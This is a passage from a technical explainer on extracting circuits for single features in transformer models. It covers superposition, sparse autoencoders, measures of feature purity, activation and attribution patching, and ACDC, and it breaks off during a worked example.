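# Extracting circuits that implement a single feature in transformer models

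## Features, circuits and the problem of explaining one feature

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its weights and activations. A feature is something the network detects internally, such as a curved edge in an image or a semicolon inside a citation. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Extracting the circuit for a single feature means finding, among what may be billions of weights, the small set of parts that determine when the feature is active and when it is zero.

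*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme for image classifiers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, a vector that starts as the embedding and to which each layer adds its output. This vector is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The residual stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

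One layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

x_mid = x_pre + Σₕ headₕ(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each stage. Some models also run the two stages side by side.)

Attention heads move information between token positions. A head first computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position it can draw on. The dot products of the query with the keys, converted into positive weights that sum to one, make up the attention pattern, and this pattern settles where the information comes from. What the head moves is a separate matter. Two further matrices, W_V and W_O, turn the stream at a source position s into the vector that the head adds at the destination t, so that the contribution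 of s to t is

A(t,s) · W_O W_V x_s

where A(t,s) is the attention weight. The product W_O W_V is the same for every text once training has ended. If an analyst holds the attention pattern fixed, what remains of the head is a linear map, and several methods for tracing features depend on that simplification.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, usually into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size: MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Each coordinate of σ(W₁x + b₁) is a neuron. The nonlinearity makes MLPs the hard part of circuit analysis, because the effect of changing one input to a neuron depends on all its other inputs. Elhage and colleagues confined most of their 2021 analysis to models without MLP layers, and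 reported much less success in understanding models that had them.

In the fragment "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the stream at the semicolon enters a layer carrying the semicolon's embedding and whatever earlier layers have added. One head's query at this position matches the key at "1969", so the head adds a vector that represents "a year comes just before". Another head matches the opening bracket and adds a vector for that. These three facts, previously spread over the text, are now in one vector, so the MLP can combine them. A neuron whose input weights align with all three, and whose bias is negative enough, outputs zero for a semicolon in a line of code and a positive value for one in a citation. The layer then adds the MLP's output to the stream, where later layers can use it.

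Putting all of this in one layer is a simplification, but the parts come from a real model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found a feature in GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model, that activates on semicolons in parenthetical citations. They traced it back to the semicolon itself, a year, a surname and an opening bracket.

### Features as directions

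Such a feature often does not have a neuron to itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

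Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a vector v in the space of a layer's activations. The dot product of the activations with v measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which v has only one nonzero entry. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and lists known counterexamples. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. As one reply in the forum thread *What is a circuit?* explains, early papers used it both for a property of the input and for the network's internal representation of that property. These can differ. For example, a direction may track citation semicolons well but still miss some of them, and a circuit for that direction will then miss them too.

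The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in a tiny model with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were frequently present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model stored all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

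Olah and colleagues saw what looks like the same thing in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its layers contains a neuron that detects cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car neuron. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still tell them apart.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis,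 partly because a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence for it.

Work on this subject often uses two tools for finding usable directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a concept a person would recognise. A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the MLP when tracing a computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes the activations at one place in the model.

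### Circuits for tasks and circuits for features

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. Later definitions also tie the subgraph to a model behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation underlying the model's behaviour on a specific task or dataset. Possible nodes include neurons and SAE latents. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes circuit discovery as a search for a minimal subgraph, given a fixed task and performance measure.

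Most published circuits are circuits for tasks in this sense. A standard example is the task of completing the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which a competent model should continue with a number above 37. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that can find the circuit responsible. A researcher supplies a set of prompts that show the pattern and a matching set that does not. ACDC then works back from the model's output towards its input, removing connections that have little effect on the output. It succeeds if the remaining graph is far sparser than the original and still performs the task well.

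A circuit for a single feature explains that feature's activation at an intermediate layer rather than the model's output, so everything above that layer can be ignored. Finding the circuit also doesn't require a task with right and wrong answers, since the feature has a value at every token of any text.

A circuit that reproduces a model's output may not reproduce a particular feature inside the model, and vice versa. Networks often have redundant routes to the same output, so a circuit can preserve the answer about the war while badly distorting one of the features involved. Conversely, a circuit that reproduces the citation-semicolon feature perfectly does not show how the model then uses that feature.

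In much of the literature, a "feature circuit" is a circuit built out of features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, applies the term to circuits whose nodes are SAE latents. Such a circuit may well explain a task and be scored at the model's output. Here, by contrast, the circuit explains a feature, whatever its nodes are.

### Stating the problem

The car neuron in InceptionV1 shows why the problem needs an exact statement. Olah and colleagues explained the neuron with a persuasive diagram of its strongest connections to the layer below, in which it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view, wheels in the lower part, and car bodies. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) raised two objections. First, the neuron has many other incoming connections, and the diagram gives no justification for ignoring them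 and no measure of how much the neuron's responses would change without them. Second, even if windows, wheels and bodies fully explain the neuron at that layer, the diagram doesn't explain how earlier layers detect a wheel.

Their formulation deals with both objections. Let Fₗ be the first l layers of the network, taken whole, and let v be the direction of the target feature. The feature is then a function of the input:

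f(x) = Fₗ(x) · v

Because Fₗ runs all the way back to the input, explaining a car feature also requires explaining the wheel features it depends on. In a transformer, we must also specify the token position at which to read the activation. If the target is a latent of an SAE or transcoder, v is the latent's encoder vector, and the encoder adds a bias to the dot product and then applies a threshold.

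Now let θ be the parameters of the network, m of them in all, and x₁ … xₙ a set of inputs. The task is to choose a second set of parameters θ′ that minimises

Σᵢ | f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ′; xᵢ) |

subject to two conditions: at most κ entries of θ′ are nonzero, and every entry either equals the original parameter or is zero. The sum measures what the car diagram left unmeasured, namely the damage done by ignoring the remaining connections. The second condition rules out retraining. Without it, one could fit a small new network that imitates the feature by some other method, and learn nothing about how the original does it. Hamblin and colleagues worked with image networks and removed weights. Work on transformers more often removes heads, neurons or latents by overwriting their activations, but the shape of the problem is the same.

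The existence of a good sparse solution is a hypothesis about trained networks and is not mathematically guaranteed. Hamblin and colleagues found such solutions for many features of image classifiers, though they could prune the network far more for some features than for others.

Trying every solution to find the best one is infeasible, because there are "m choose κ" ways to keep κ of m parameters, and this number is too large even for coarse parts. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has 234 components when only whole attention heads and whole MLP layers are counted, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to keep 20 of them, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need over a trillion years. A target halfway up the model rules out the upper half of the components, but the remaining 117 still have about 10³⁵ subsets of all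 sizes. The same model has 239,616 MLP neurons, and the number of subsets of these has more than 72,000 digits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated circuits in tiny MLPs trained on two-input logic gates, but tested only those that left out more than 30% of the components, because the full list was too long. Practical methods therefore estimate how much each part matters and keep the parts with the highest estimates, or learn which parts to keep by gradient descent.

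The formula does not specify which inputs to use or which v to explain, and both choices affect the answer. If a latent is zero on all but one token in ten thousand, an empty circuit that always returns zero would have an average error close to zero on randomly chosen text. The inputs therefore have to include enough cases where the latent is active, along with near misses where it might wrongly become active. As for v, the problem is equally well defined whether it is the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean or a clean detector of citation semicolons. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the neuron would have to reproduce all four responses, and a reader could easily mistake four mechanisms for one complicated one.

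## What it means for a feature to be pure

The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is clearly not pure. A latent that is active on citation semicolons and on nothing else clearly is. Most units lie somewhere in between, and researchers judge them by at least four definitions, which have no settled names:

1. Coherence: all the inputs that strongly activate the unit share one concept.
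2. Specificity: the unit is active on inputs that match its written description and inactive on others.
3. Single circuit: exactly one subgraph of the network produces the activation.
4. Selective control: changing the unit's activation changes one concept in the model's output and leaves others alone.

A unit can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a neuron that responds to citations and to Korean text, described as "citations or Korean text", isn't coherent but can be perfectly specific. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring descriptions, allows a feature to encode "multiple, even entirely unrelated topics" as long as the description covers them all. That is reasonable for judging descriptions but less helpful for extracting circuits, because the neuron may well have two mechanisms however good its description is.

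### Distances between the strongest examples

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned coherence into a number for image models. They take the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly and crop each to the region that matters. CLIP, a separate model that gives similar images similar vectors, converts the crops into embeddings. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into two groups, and the score is

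mean distance between groups − mean distance within groups

A large difference between the average distance between groups and the average distance within them indicates two distinct meanings. The same calculation works for text with a text-embedding model. Suppose a unit's four strongest examples are two citations and two lines of Korean. The two pairs within groups have an average distance of 0.2, and the four pairs between groups have an average of 0.9, so the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For a purer unit, all four examples might be citations, which the algorithm still has to split into two groups, perhaps medical and legal. If the average distance is 0.5 between groups and 0.4 within them, the score is 0.1.

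The measure works less well for units with more than two meanings. If we add two HTTP requests to the mixed unit's examples, again 0.2 apart and 0.9 from everything else, one of the two groups must hold two concepts. The average distance within groups then rises to 0.6 and the score falls to 0.3, so the unit looks purer even though it has become more mixed. A unit that responded to everything would score about zero, like a perfectly pure one. The score is therefore informative only alongside the distance within groups, which is small for a pure unit and large for an indiscriminate one.

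Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) allow for more meanings per unit in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They draw 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model describe each cluster. They score the unit by the average similarity of the five descriptions, and a low score indicates that the unit is polysemantic. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

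In the same study, SAE latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, had the most uniform descriptions of any units tested, but those descriptions predicted activations poorly. Kopf and colleagues measured how often a text written to fit a description activated the unit more than a control text did, where 50% is chance. With the best of the five descriptions, this happened 85% of the time for GPT-2 XL neurons and 54% for the Gemma latents. Part of the gap may arise because their formula counts ties as failures and a sparse latent is exactly zero on most texts. Still, five similar descriptions could mean either that the unit represents one concept or that the description method repeated the same vague guess.

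### Why the strongest activations mislead

Both measures start from a unit's strongest activations, as do most published descriptions of features. There are three problems with this.

People usually find a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activate a direction, even a random one, so an apparent shared concept is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT's final layer and found a shared pattern in 80% of cases. They also found one in 82% of cases for random directions, but in only 14% for randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of text the sentences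 came from.

The list of top examples can also miss inputs that activate the unit more weakly. If a unit's activation reaches 10 on citations but only 3 on Korean text, its top hundred examples may contain no Korean. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) addresses this by dividing a latent's activations into 20 bands, from weakest to strongest, and drawing 100 examples from across them.

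Finally, a list of activating inputs cannot show which inputs do not activate the unit. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a transcoder latent in Qwen3-4B that had the automatic description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". They tested this description on new sentences written by a language model. The latent was zero on "won't" and "don't" and detected only "can't". It was coherent, but it would have been a mistake to look for a circuit for "negative contractions".

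### Scoring a unit against its description

Puri and colleagues combine four scores, which cover specificity and part of selective control.

Clarity measures whether the description is good enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare each one with randomly drawn texts. If P is the proportion of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, Clarity is |2P − 1|, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

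Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contains the concept, and the ambiguous 1s are left out.

Purity uses the same rated texts, ranked by activation, and is their average precision:

Purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Here rⱼ is the share of all concept texts that lie above the j-th threshold, and pⱼ is the share of texts above that threshold that contain the concept. Suppose two of four texts contain the concept. Purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83 if they rank first and third, and 0.5 if they rank second and fourth.

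Faithfulness measures influence on the output. The researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, let the model continue random texts, and record the share of continuations that contain the concept. With R₀ as the share when the unit is set to zero and R_max as the highest share at any factor,

Faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

A rise from 5% to 24% gives 0.2. (The faithfulness of a circuit, meaning how closely it reproduces the original activation, is a different quantity.)

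Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen units of each type in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The averages were:

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE latents, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| SAE latents, dictionary of 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The latents score at most 0.08 higher than the neurons on Purity. Changing the descriptions has a larger effect. With descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, the average for the smaller dictionary drops from 0.69 to 0.60. When Puri and colleagues varied the language model that writes the descriptions, average Purity ranged from 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.73 for GPT-4o. The score therefore depends on both the unit and its description, and a low value may mean that the unit is mixed or that the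 description is bad. Puri and colleagues suspect bad descriptions in the case of the larger dictionary, whose narrower concepts are harder to put into words.

A unit can also have a high Purity score when its label is wrong. One unit in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Its Purity is high because the natural texts that activate it do mention a belt. Only its low Clarity score reveals the mistake, because newly written texts about belts do not activate the unit.

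Faithfulness covers only half of selective control, because it measures whether the described concept becomes more common but not what else changes. Shi and colleagues describe some of the few tests that look at side effects, mostly outside language models. In one, on models of clinical recordings, researchers could suppress some concepts separately, but could not suppress age and pathology independently of each other. In another, researchers tried to erase concepts from image generators by forcing the relevant latents negative. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images had visible artefacts, compared with 1–2% normally. When the researchers used the latents of one such method only to find the affected regions, and edited those regions by other means, its artefact rate fell from 57% to 16%. This suggests that the latents were specific enough to locate the concept but did not give selective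 control over it.

### Latents are not pure by construction

SAEs and transcoders exist largely to produce purer units than neurons, but their latents are not guaranteed to be pure. An SAE's training objective has two main terms, one for reconstruction error and one for the number or size of active latents. Neither term measures whether a latent represents a clean concept, and both can favour latents that don't.

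Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This kind of split is harmless and sometimes useful, but splitting doesn't always reveal real structure. Shi and colleagues cite a constructed example in which the data come from two clusters, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a better training score than the best dictionary of two. The same research found that the position of a name in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents in GPT2-small, most of them active on small sets of prompts with no discernible theme.

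Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It agrees well with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the first letter from the activations, and has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Yet the latent is zero on the word "short". A different latent, which detects "short", is active instead and also encodes that the word starts with S. When the researchers removed the first-letter direction from this second latent, ablating it no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the letter.

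Absorption happens because of the sparsity term. Since "short" starts with S, an SAE can represent it with two active latents, or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switch the "starts with S" latent off. Both options reconstruct the input equally well, but the second uses one fewer active latent. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature is present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, always together with the general one. Clean latents would average 0.30 active per input. Absorption reduces this to 0.25, and the SAE learned the absorbed version.

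The absorbed latent is still coherent, since everything that activates it starts with S, but it now detects "starts with S and is not 'short'". Its circuit must therefore include a negative input from whatever represents the word "short". This connection results entirely from the SAE's training, not from how the model spells.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average absorption rates reached about 35% of the cases the probe got right, and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These figures depend on hand-picked thresholds and a single spelling task. The original test also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because it ablated the word's own position, and attention had already moved the letter information elsewhere. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025)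 describes a later version that measures each latent's contribution to the probe direction without ablation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when the opposite merger pays off, with one general latent replacing several specific ones. They represent each child concept, such as apple or pear, as a shared parent direction (fruit) plus a part of its own with size α. Suppose k children are present at once and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

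λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four. SAEs trained on simulated data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this "absorption", which is confusing because the damage is different. The result here is a "fruit" latent that cannot distinguish apples from pears, rather than a "starts with S" latent that misses some words starting with S.

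Some latents have more than one meaning. Han and colleagues describe one in the open model GPT-OSS-20B that activates strongly on "terrestrial" and weakly on "aquatic" when the two words appear together in a list of habitats. It is debatable whether those are two concepts or one.

### Does one concept mean one circuit?

In *PURE*, Dreyer and colleagues assume that "a unique subgraph exists" for each pure feature. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *DUNE*, that if two inputs with different concepts activate the same unit, the network must have used different upstream circuits. If this is right, a mixed unit can be separated into its meanings without relying on anyone's interpretation of the examples. The direct support in *PURE* is a set of plots in which the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron cluster by which neurons in the layer below contributed.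 The plots show that some neurons can be activated through several routes, but not that each concept has exactly one route.

"Exactly one subgraph" cannot be literally right, because the whole network below the unit produces its activation, and so does any sufficient part of that network with unneeded components added. A better definition would require a unique smallest subgraph that reproduces the activation to within some tolerance. A pure unit can fail even this requirement. If two attention heads both copy the year to the semicolon in a citation, either may be enough, which would leave two equally small circuits.

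Several different circuits can detect the same concept. A unit for semicolons in citations might activate because of a year and an opening bracket in one text, and because of "et al." in another. A later unit that summed the lowercase and capital L latents would detect "starts with L" in two ways. Both units are coherent, but judging purity by the number of circuits would wrongly label them as mixed.

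Conversely, two concepts can share a single circuit. If a neuron in the layer below responds to both citations and Korean text, and the target unit takes its input from that neuron, both concepts reach the target through the same connection. An analyst counting circuits at that layer then finds only one. Replacing the lower neuron with latents may separate the routes again, so the number of circuits depends partly on what the analyst uses as nodes. Bağcı and colleagues allow for some sharing by dividing an upstream unit's weight equally among all the concepts when no concept or group of concepts clearly dominates it. But if circuits can overlap, the analyst has to decide how much they can overlap and still count as different. All of this is possible in principle, but how often it happens in trained transformers is an empirical question.

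Defining "pure" as "has one circuit" is also circular, because finding one circuit for a unit then makes it pure by definition, whether or not its inputs have anything in common. The count can also depend on the method. The clustering algorithm in *PURE* returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so when set to two it will find two circuits in any neuron, even a perfectly pure one. Bağcı and colleagues use an algorithm that infers the number from the data, which helps, though its settings may also affect the count.

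Purity can be measured independently of circuits, with the link between the two treated as a hypothesis. Dreyer and colleagues do this in practice, judging their results by distances between CLIP embeddings, which is a test of coherence. The hypothesis is that grouping inputs by circuit gives the same groups as grouping them by meaning, which could be false. Golimblevskaia and colleagues expect the groupings to differ sometimes. They cluster by circuit because clustering by meaning ignores the mechanism and, in their view, isn't always sufficient.

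### How finely to cut concepts

Coherence and selective control refer to one concept, specificity refers to a written description, and the single-circuit definition refers to one subgraph. None of these four criteria determines how large a concept is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to illustrate this difficulty. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity term favours the nine, although the six are arguably more basic. Every latent in either dictionary could pass a coherence test.

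To see whether real latents break down in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions learned by a first one. A latent for "Einstein" decomposed into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". According to Shi and colleagues, about four components per latent accounted for 55% of the variance in the first SAE's directions. The decomposition is therefore incomplete, and because the test examined only the SAE's weights, it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

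Interventions don't necessarily identify the unit either. Zhang and colleagues added parent directions to the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, which made the parent category more likely as an output. Adding a child direction had the same median effect. The experiment shows that the family of directions affects the model's output, but not whether the unit is the parent ("fruit") or the child ("apple").

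In practice, the choice of method determines how broad or narrow the concepts are. The embedding model sets this when measuring coherence, the wording of the description when measuring specificity, the choice of nodes when counting circuits, and the list of monitored side effects when testing selective control. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes. This choice changes what circuit extraction has to explain. A "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent have different encoder vectors, so they define different functions f(x), and only the "blue square" circuit has to include the parts that detect shape.

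## Scoring upstream parts by patching and by gradients

After choosing a target f(x), an analyst has to find the earlier parts of the model that drive it. Most methods score each part or connection separately and build the circuit from those with high scores. The most direct way to score a part is to change its activation and measure how the feature changes. Gradients can estimate the same score with much less compute, though the estimate is sometimes poor.

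### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs of the model, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). For the feature that detects semicolons in citations, the runs would be:

1. Run the model on a text where the feature is active, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and store every activation. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a matched text where the feature is inactive, and store those activations too. "(Poeck, Berlin; Rinn, London)" might do, provided that the semicolon keeps its token position and the feature really is zero there.
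3. Run the clean text again, but overwrite the activation of one part n with its value from step 2. Recompute everything that depends on n, and read off the feature.

With x as the clean text and x′ as the matched one, the score of part n is

I(n) = f(x | n ← n(x′)) − f(x)

If the feature's activation falls from 4 to 1, the score is −3. Researchers usually average these scores over many pairs of texts. Most published studies use the change in the model's output, but the procedure works for any number the model computes. When that number is a feature's activation, each run can stop at the feature's layer.

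The scores can only identify parts whose activations differ between the original and matched texts, because copying an identical activation changes nothing. The Berlin text still has an opening bracket, so a head that detects the bracket will score about zero, even if the feature would vanish without that head. Finding it requires another matched text that has years but no bracket. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that every method it tested was very sensitive to the choice of matched prompts.

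Overwriting activations with zero or with an average avoids the need for a matched text. The objection, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov discuss in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), is that zeros may lie outside the range the rest of the model normally receives, so the model can break even when the part was unimportant. (The replacement value also affects how well a finished circuit scores.)

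The three steps above use noising, which removes information from a clean run to test whether the feature needs a part. Denoising copies one activation from the clean run into a run on the matched text, to test whether that part is enough to bring the feature back. Noising misses redundant parts. If two heads both copy the year to the semicolon and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the feature back. Denoising misses parts that only work together, so if the feature needs both a year and a bracket, restoring either one alone does nothing, even though removing either one switches the feature off.

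### Nodes and edges

Patching a node changes what every later part receives from it, so the node's score includes both its direct and indirect effects on the target. For example, a head in layer 2 might add "a year comes just before" to the residual stream. The target in layer 6 may use this directly, or a neuron in layer 4 may use it and pass on something derived from it.

Patching an edge changes what only one later part receives. This is possible because the input to any part v is a sum of the outputs z_u of all earlier parts u, so an analyst can replace a single term of the sum and leave the other readers of u alone. Hanna and colleagues write the input to v, with some edges patched and others kept, as

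Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where i_uv is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a patched one, and z′_u is the output of u on the matched text. Patching the edge from the layer 2 head to the target isolates the direct route. Path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, does the same for longer routes through several parts.

The extra detail requires many more runs. GPT2-small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, but it has 32,491 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. For a transcoder latent in the sixth of the twelve layers, only about 7,500 of these edges are upstream, and each run covers less than half the model. Scoring them still takes about 7,500 runs for every pair of texts, even though the smallest parts are whole heads and MLP layers. If each neuron at each token position counts as a separate part, a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter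 model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion parts, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*.

### ACDC, step by step

Patching one part at a time doesn't show what happens when many parts are missing at once, as they are in a circuit. ACDC deals with this by testing each edge in a graph that already lacks the edges it has discarded:

1. Start with H equal to the full graph G, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
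2. At each node v, go through the edges w → v that enter it.
3. Remove the edge temporarily, so that v receives w's activation from the matched text.
4. Make the removal permanent if D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ. Otherwise put the edge back.

D measures how far the reduced graph's output is from the full model's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. The standard choice for D is the KL divergence between the two next-token probability distributions. On the task of completing a war's end year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT2-small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68.

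To explain a feature, the search starts at that feature rather than at the model's output. A feature's activation is a single number rather than a distribution, so D becomes the average of |f(x) − f_H(x, x′)|, where f is the feature's activation in the full model and f_H is its activation in the reduced graph.

The threshold τ is now in units of activation, so a value of 0.1 is strict for a latent that reaches 50 and lax for one that reaches 0.5. It therefore makes sense to divide the error by the latent's typical active value.

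The absolute difference also counts a rise in the feature's activation as damage, which helps ACDC keep edges that suppress the feature. If D only favored high activations, ACDC would discard the negative input that keeps the "starts with S" latent at zero on "short". Even with the absolute difference, that edge only matters on texts that contain "short", so the clean texts must include near misses like this, each paired with a text where the latent is active.

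ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two heads are redundant, it removes the one it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and must then keep the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports one experiment where the order made a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times under each of their conditions and got different sets of edges, although the circuits performed the same computation. ACDC is also slow, since it needs a forward pass for each edge it tests.

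### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these thousands of runs with a linear estimate. Let g(a) be the value of the feature in the clean run when part n has activation a and everything after n is recomputed. If a is the clean activation and a′ the one from the matched text, patching measures g(a′) − g(a). A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

g(a′) ≈ g(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇g(a)

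and therefore

I(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂f/∂n, with the gradient taken in the clean run.

Backpropagation computes the gradient of f with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Scoring every part by gradients for one pair of texts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are. Real patching takes the same two forward passes plus another for each part.

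Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the version for edges. Patching the edge u → v changes the input of v by z′_u − z_u, so the score is that difference multiplied by the gradient of f with respect to v's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with circuits already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two of them.

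This is surprising, because EAP scores were poor estimates of the real patching effects. In a case study of a small model that completes Python documentation, the two had an R² of only 0.27, and the scores were typically about twice the real effect. Apparently a rough ranking is enough to find most of the important edges.

Kramár and colleagues rank the parts by attribution patching and then run the actual patches on the highest-ranked ones. This second step removes parts with inflated scores, but it misses important parts whose estimated scores are near zero, because those never get patched. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, likewise keeps the 3,000 edges with the highest gradient scores before starting a slower search.

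The gradient estimate requires a measured quantity whose gradient is nonzero in the clean run. The KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of the squared error between a feature's activation and its clean value. An analyst should therefore differentiate the feature's activation itself, even if the final circuit will be judged by the squared error.

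### A worked example

The methods disagree even on very small problems. Consider a target that needs two inputs:

f = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5)

In the clean run, u₁ = u₂ = 1, so f = 0.5. In the other run, u₁ = u₂ = 0, so f = 0. The total change to explain is 0.5.

Setting u₁ to 0 in the clean run gives ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so removing u₁ lowers the activation by 0.5, and so does removing u₂. The two effects add up to 1, twice the total. Both measurements are correct, but the inputs act jointly, so removing either one eliminates the whole activation and the sum counts the same 0.5 twice.

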